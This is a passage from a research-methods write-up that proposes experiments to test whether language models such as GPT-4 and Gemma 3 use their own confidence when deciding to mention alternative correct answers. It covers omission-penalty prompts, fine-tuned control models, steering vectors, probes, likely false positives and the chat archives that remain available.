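A second vector could test the other version of the confidence account. Researchers would build it by contrasting questions that have one right answer with questions that have several, while keeping the model's confidence in its first answer equal. If this vector changed how often the model mentioned alternative answers and the first vector didn't, the model would be responding to whether its answer is unique rather than whether it is right.

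### Changing the stated cost of omission

The prompt can also state what an omission costs. Suppose it deducts m points for each right answer left out and 1 point for each wrong answer added. If the model thinks an alternative is right with probability a, adding it changes the expected score by

$$a\,m - (1 - a)$$

The alternative is worth adding when a is greater than 1/(1 + m). That threshold is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.2 for m = 4 and 0.1 for m = 9. A model that gives 8,011 a probability of 0.3 should leave it out when m is 1 and include it when m is 4. If the model gives a number a probability of 0.05, it should leave that number out in all three cases.

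An overall rise in mentions would be weak evidence, because a model could respond to a warning about omissions by always listing more. Confidence matters only if the answers the model adds first are the ones it gave the highest probability in the earlier phase. The prompts should differ only in the value of m, because in Moon's abstention experiments one line about the permitted replies changed behaviour far more than the stated scores did.

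This manipulation tests whether a model can use its confidence when told to. A model that passes might still follow a fixed rule in ordinary conversation. The steering experiment is the more direct test because it doesn't need such an instruction.

### Control models with known policies

If the experiment finds no effect of confidence, either there is none or the test is too weak to detect it. Researchers can tell which by fine-tuning two copies of the same open-weight model, one on replies that mention alternatives at random and the other on replies that follow the 3 − 5C formula, using the confidence measured in the original model.

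The two copies should mention alternatives equally often overall. If the three confidence levels in the worked example are equally common, the confidence-guided copy mentions them 50% of the time on average, so the fixed-rule copy should be trained to do so 50% of the time too. With the overall rates matched, the test has to detect how mentions depend on confidence.

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) is a close precedent for recovering a trained policy from behaviour. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options according to randomly chosen weights for the options' features, using training examples that contained the choices but not the weights. Logistic regression on the models' later choices gave estimates that correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. Similarly, a regression on the confidence-guided copy's replies should give an intercept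 near 3 and a slope near −5, while the slope for the fixed-rule copy should be near 0.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's choices follow the policy it was taught from whether its self-report matches its choices. Researchers should make the same distinction here, because a copy that follows the 3 − 5C formula would count as confidence-guided even if it couldn't describe the formula.

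The confidence-guided copy could also learn a shortcut, such as mentioning alternatives whenever the subject is obscure. Researchers should test it on new subjects and measure its confidence again, because fine-tuning may have changed it. For a stricter check, they could train a third copy to mention alternatives according to subject alone. Its free replies might resemble those of the confidence-guided copy, but only the confidence-guided copy should respond to steering.

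### Detecting self-assessment beyond the output distribution

A model could pass all these tests by using nothing more than the probabilities of its possible answers. To find out whether it also uses a separate assessment, researchers can fit

$$\log \frac{P(\text{mention})}{1 - P(\text{mention})} = \beta_0 + \beta_D D + \beta_S S$$

D stands for measures of the output distribution, such as the top two probabilities and the entropy over sampled answers. S is the self-assessment, taken from a confidence rating or a probe at the end of the answer. If adding S to a predictive model that already includes D improves its predictions for new questions, S carries relevant information that D lacks.

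That information may still come from the output distribution if D describes the distribution poorly. Researchers should therefore include the alternative answers in D. Kumaran and colleagues' summaries of token probability left these out. Researchers can also check the method on another control model, trained to mention an alternative only when that alternative's probability is high. If S appears to matter for that model too, D is incomplete.

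Steering the model with a confidence vector gives a stronger test. Researchers can first remove the part that this vector shares with a vector for token probability, as Kumaran did for abstention, and then confirm that steering with the remainder barely changes the probabilities of the answers. If it still changes whether the model mentions alternative answers, that would be good evidence of a confidence signal separate from token probability.

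Another check uses pairs of questions for which the model has nearly the same output distribution. For example, it might split its answers evenly between two numbers when both are right, and also when only one is right and it is uncertain which. If it mentions the second number at different rates in the two cases, something besides that distribution must affect the rate. That could be a clue in the question rather than the model's confidence.

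Outside predictors help to separate these possibilities. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a strict criterion from earlier work: a model's report about itself should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Researchers could give a second model the question and the first answer, and train it to predict whether the reply will mention an alternative. If the second model predicts this as well as S does, the result gives no evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The first model might still be using its confidence, since confidence can track difficulty that an outsider can also see.

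### False positives

Several other causes could make a model appear to use its confidence:

| Cause | How it would show |
|---|---|
| Several right answers look like low confidence | Entropy predicts mentions, but ratings of individual answers do not |
| Hard or obscure subjects attract lists | Another model's confidence predicts mentions equally well, and steering has no effect |
| A "single-answer" question has several right answers | People checking the replies find that the added answers are right |
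| The wording invites or forbids a list | A paraphrase changes the rate at every confidence level |
| The model finds the alternative while writing | Mentions depend on extra reasoning, and a probe finds no sign of the alternative when the first answer ends |
| The steering vector promotes hedging words | The model adds "or" and invented answers to questions that have no real alternative |
| Steering disrupts the network | Random vectors of the same length have a similar effect |
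| The judge model miscounts | People disagree with its labels for hedges and rejected answers |

The trained copies provide a check on the whole procedure. If the fixed-rule copy also appears to use its confidence, something is wrong with the questions, the scoring or the analysis.

### What researchers can still run

Researchers can run every step on open-weight models. Gemma 3 27B is a good first choice because Kumaran and colleagues have already located activations that affect its stated confidence. The test should also include OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

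Until the API shuts down on 14 January 2027, researchers can measure GPT-4o's probabilities, sampled answers and self-reports, ask the questions freely and vary the stated penalty, but they can't use probes or steering. They should save repeated replies and log probabilities now, so that later researchers can rescore the replies when it's no longer possible to sample new ones.

Few groups could train GPT-4o control models, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to organisations that have not used it recently. The remaining customers cannot start new training from 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down any fine-tuned copies when it shuts down GPT-4o.

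Outside researchers have only saved replies from GPT-4 to work with. The most useful archive may be *WildChat*, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. It contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The original GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314) produced 7.1% of them, or about 74,000, and later GPT-4 Turbo previews produced another 17%.

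Only a small part of the archive is relevant. Zhao and colleagues classified 6.3% of the opening prompts in a sample of 1,000 English conversations as requests for facts. If that share holds for gpt-4-0314 and about half of its conversations are in English, the archive has roughly 2,500 suitable replies. If a fifth of the questions have more than one right answer, about the rate that *A²Search* found for a set of real search queries, around 500 of those replies remain.

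Researchers could directly measure the behaviour in ordinary use by counting how often GPT-4 mentioned another right answer in those 500 replies. They could not measure GPT-4's confidence, because each question has only one saved reply and no token probabilities. They could use an open-weight model's confidence as a proxy for each question's difficulty. If GPT-4 mentioned alternatives equally often on easy and hard questions, that would be some evidence for a fixed rule. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the subject of the questions might have caused it.

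Larger archives exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, and ShareChat, which includes 94,086 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Researchers would first have to separate GPT-4's replies from those of other models. The ShareChat conversations are also probably unusual, since someone thought each one worth publishing.

Only OpenAI could run the full experiment on GPT-4, assuming it has kept the weights. If it arranged dedicated capacity for GPT-4, some developers could ask the model new questions, but probes and steering require the weights. OpenAI could also give the same questions to the version from before post-training, and check whether the reward model scored "11" above "11 or 13" when both answers were right.
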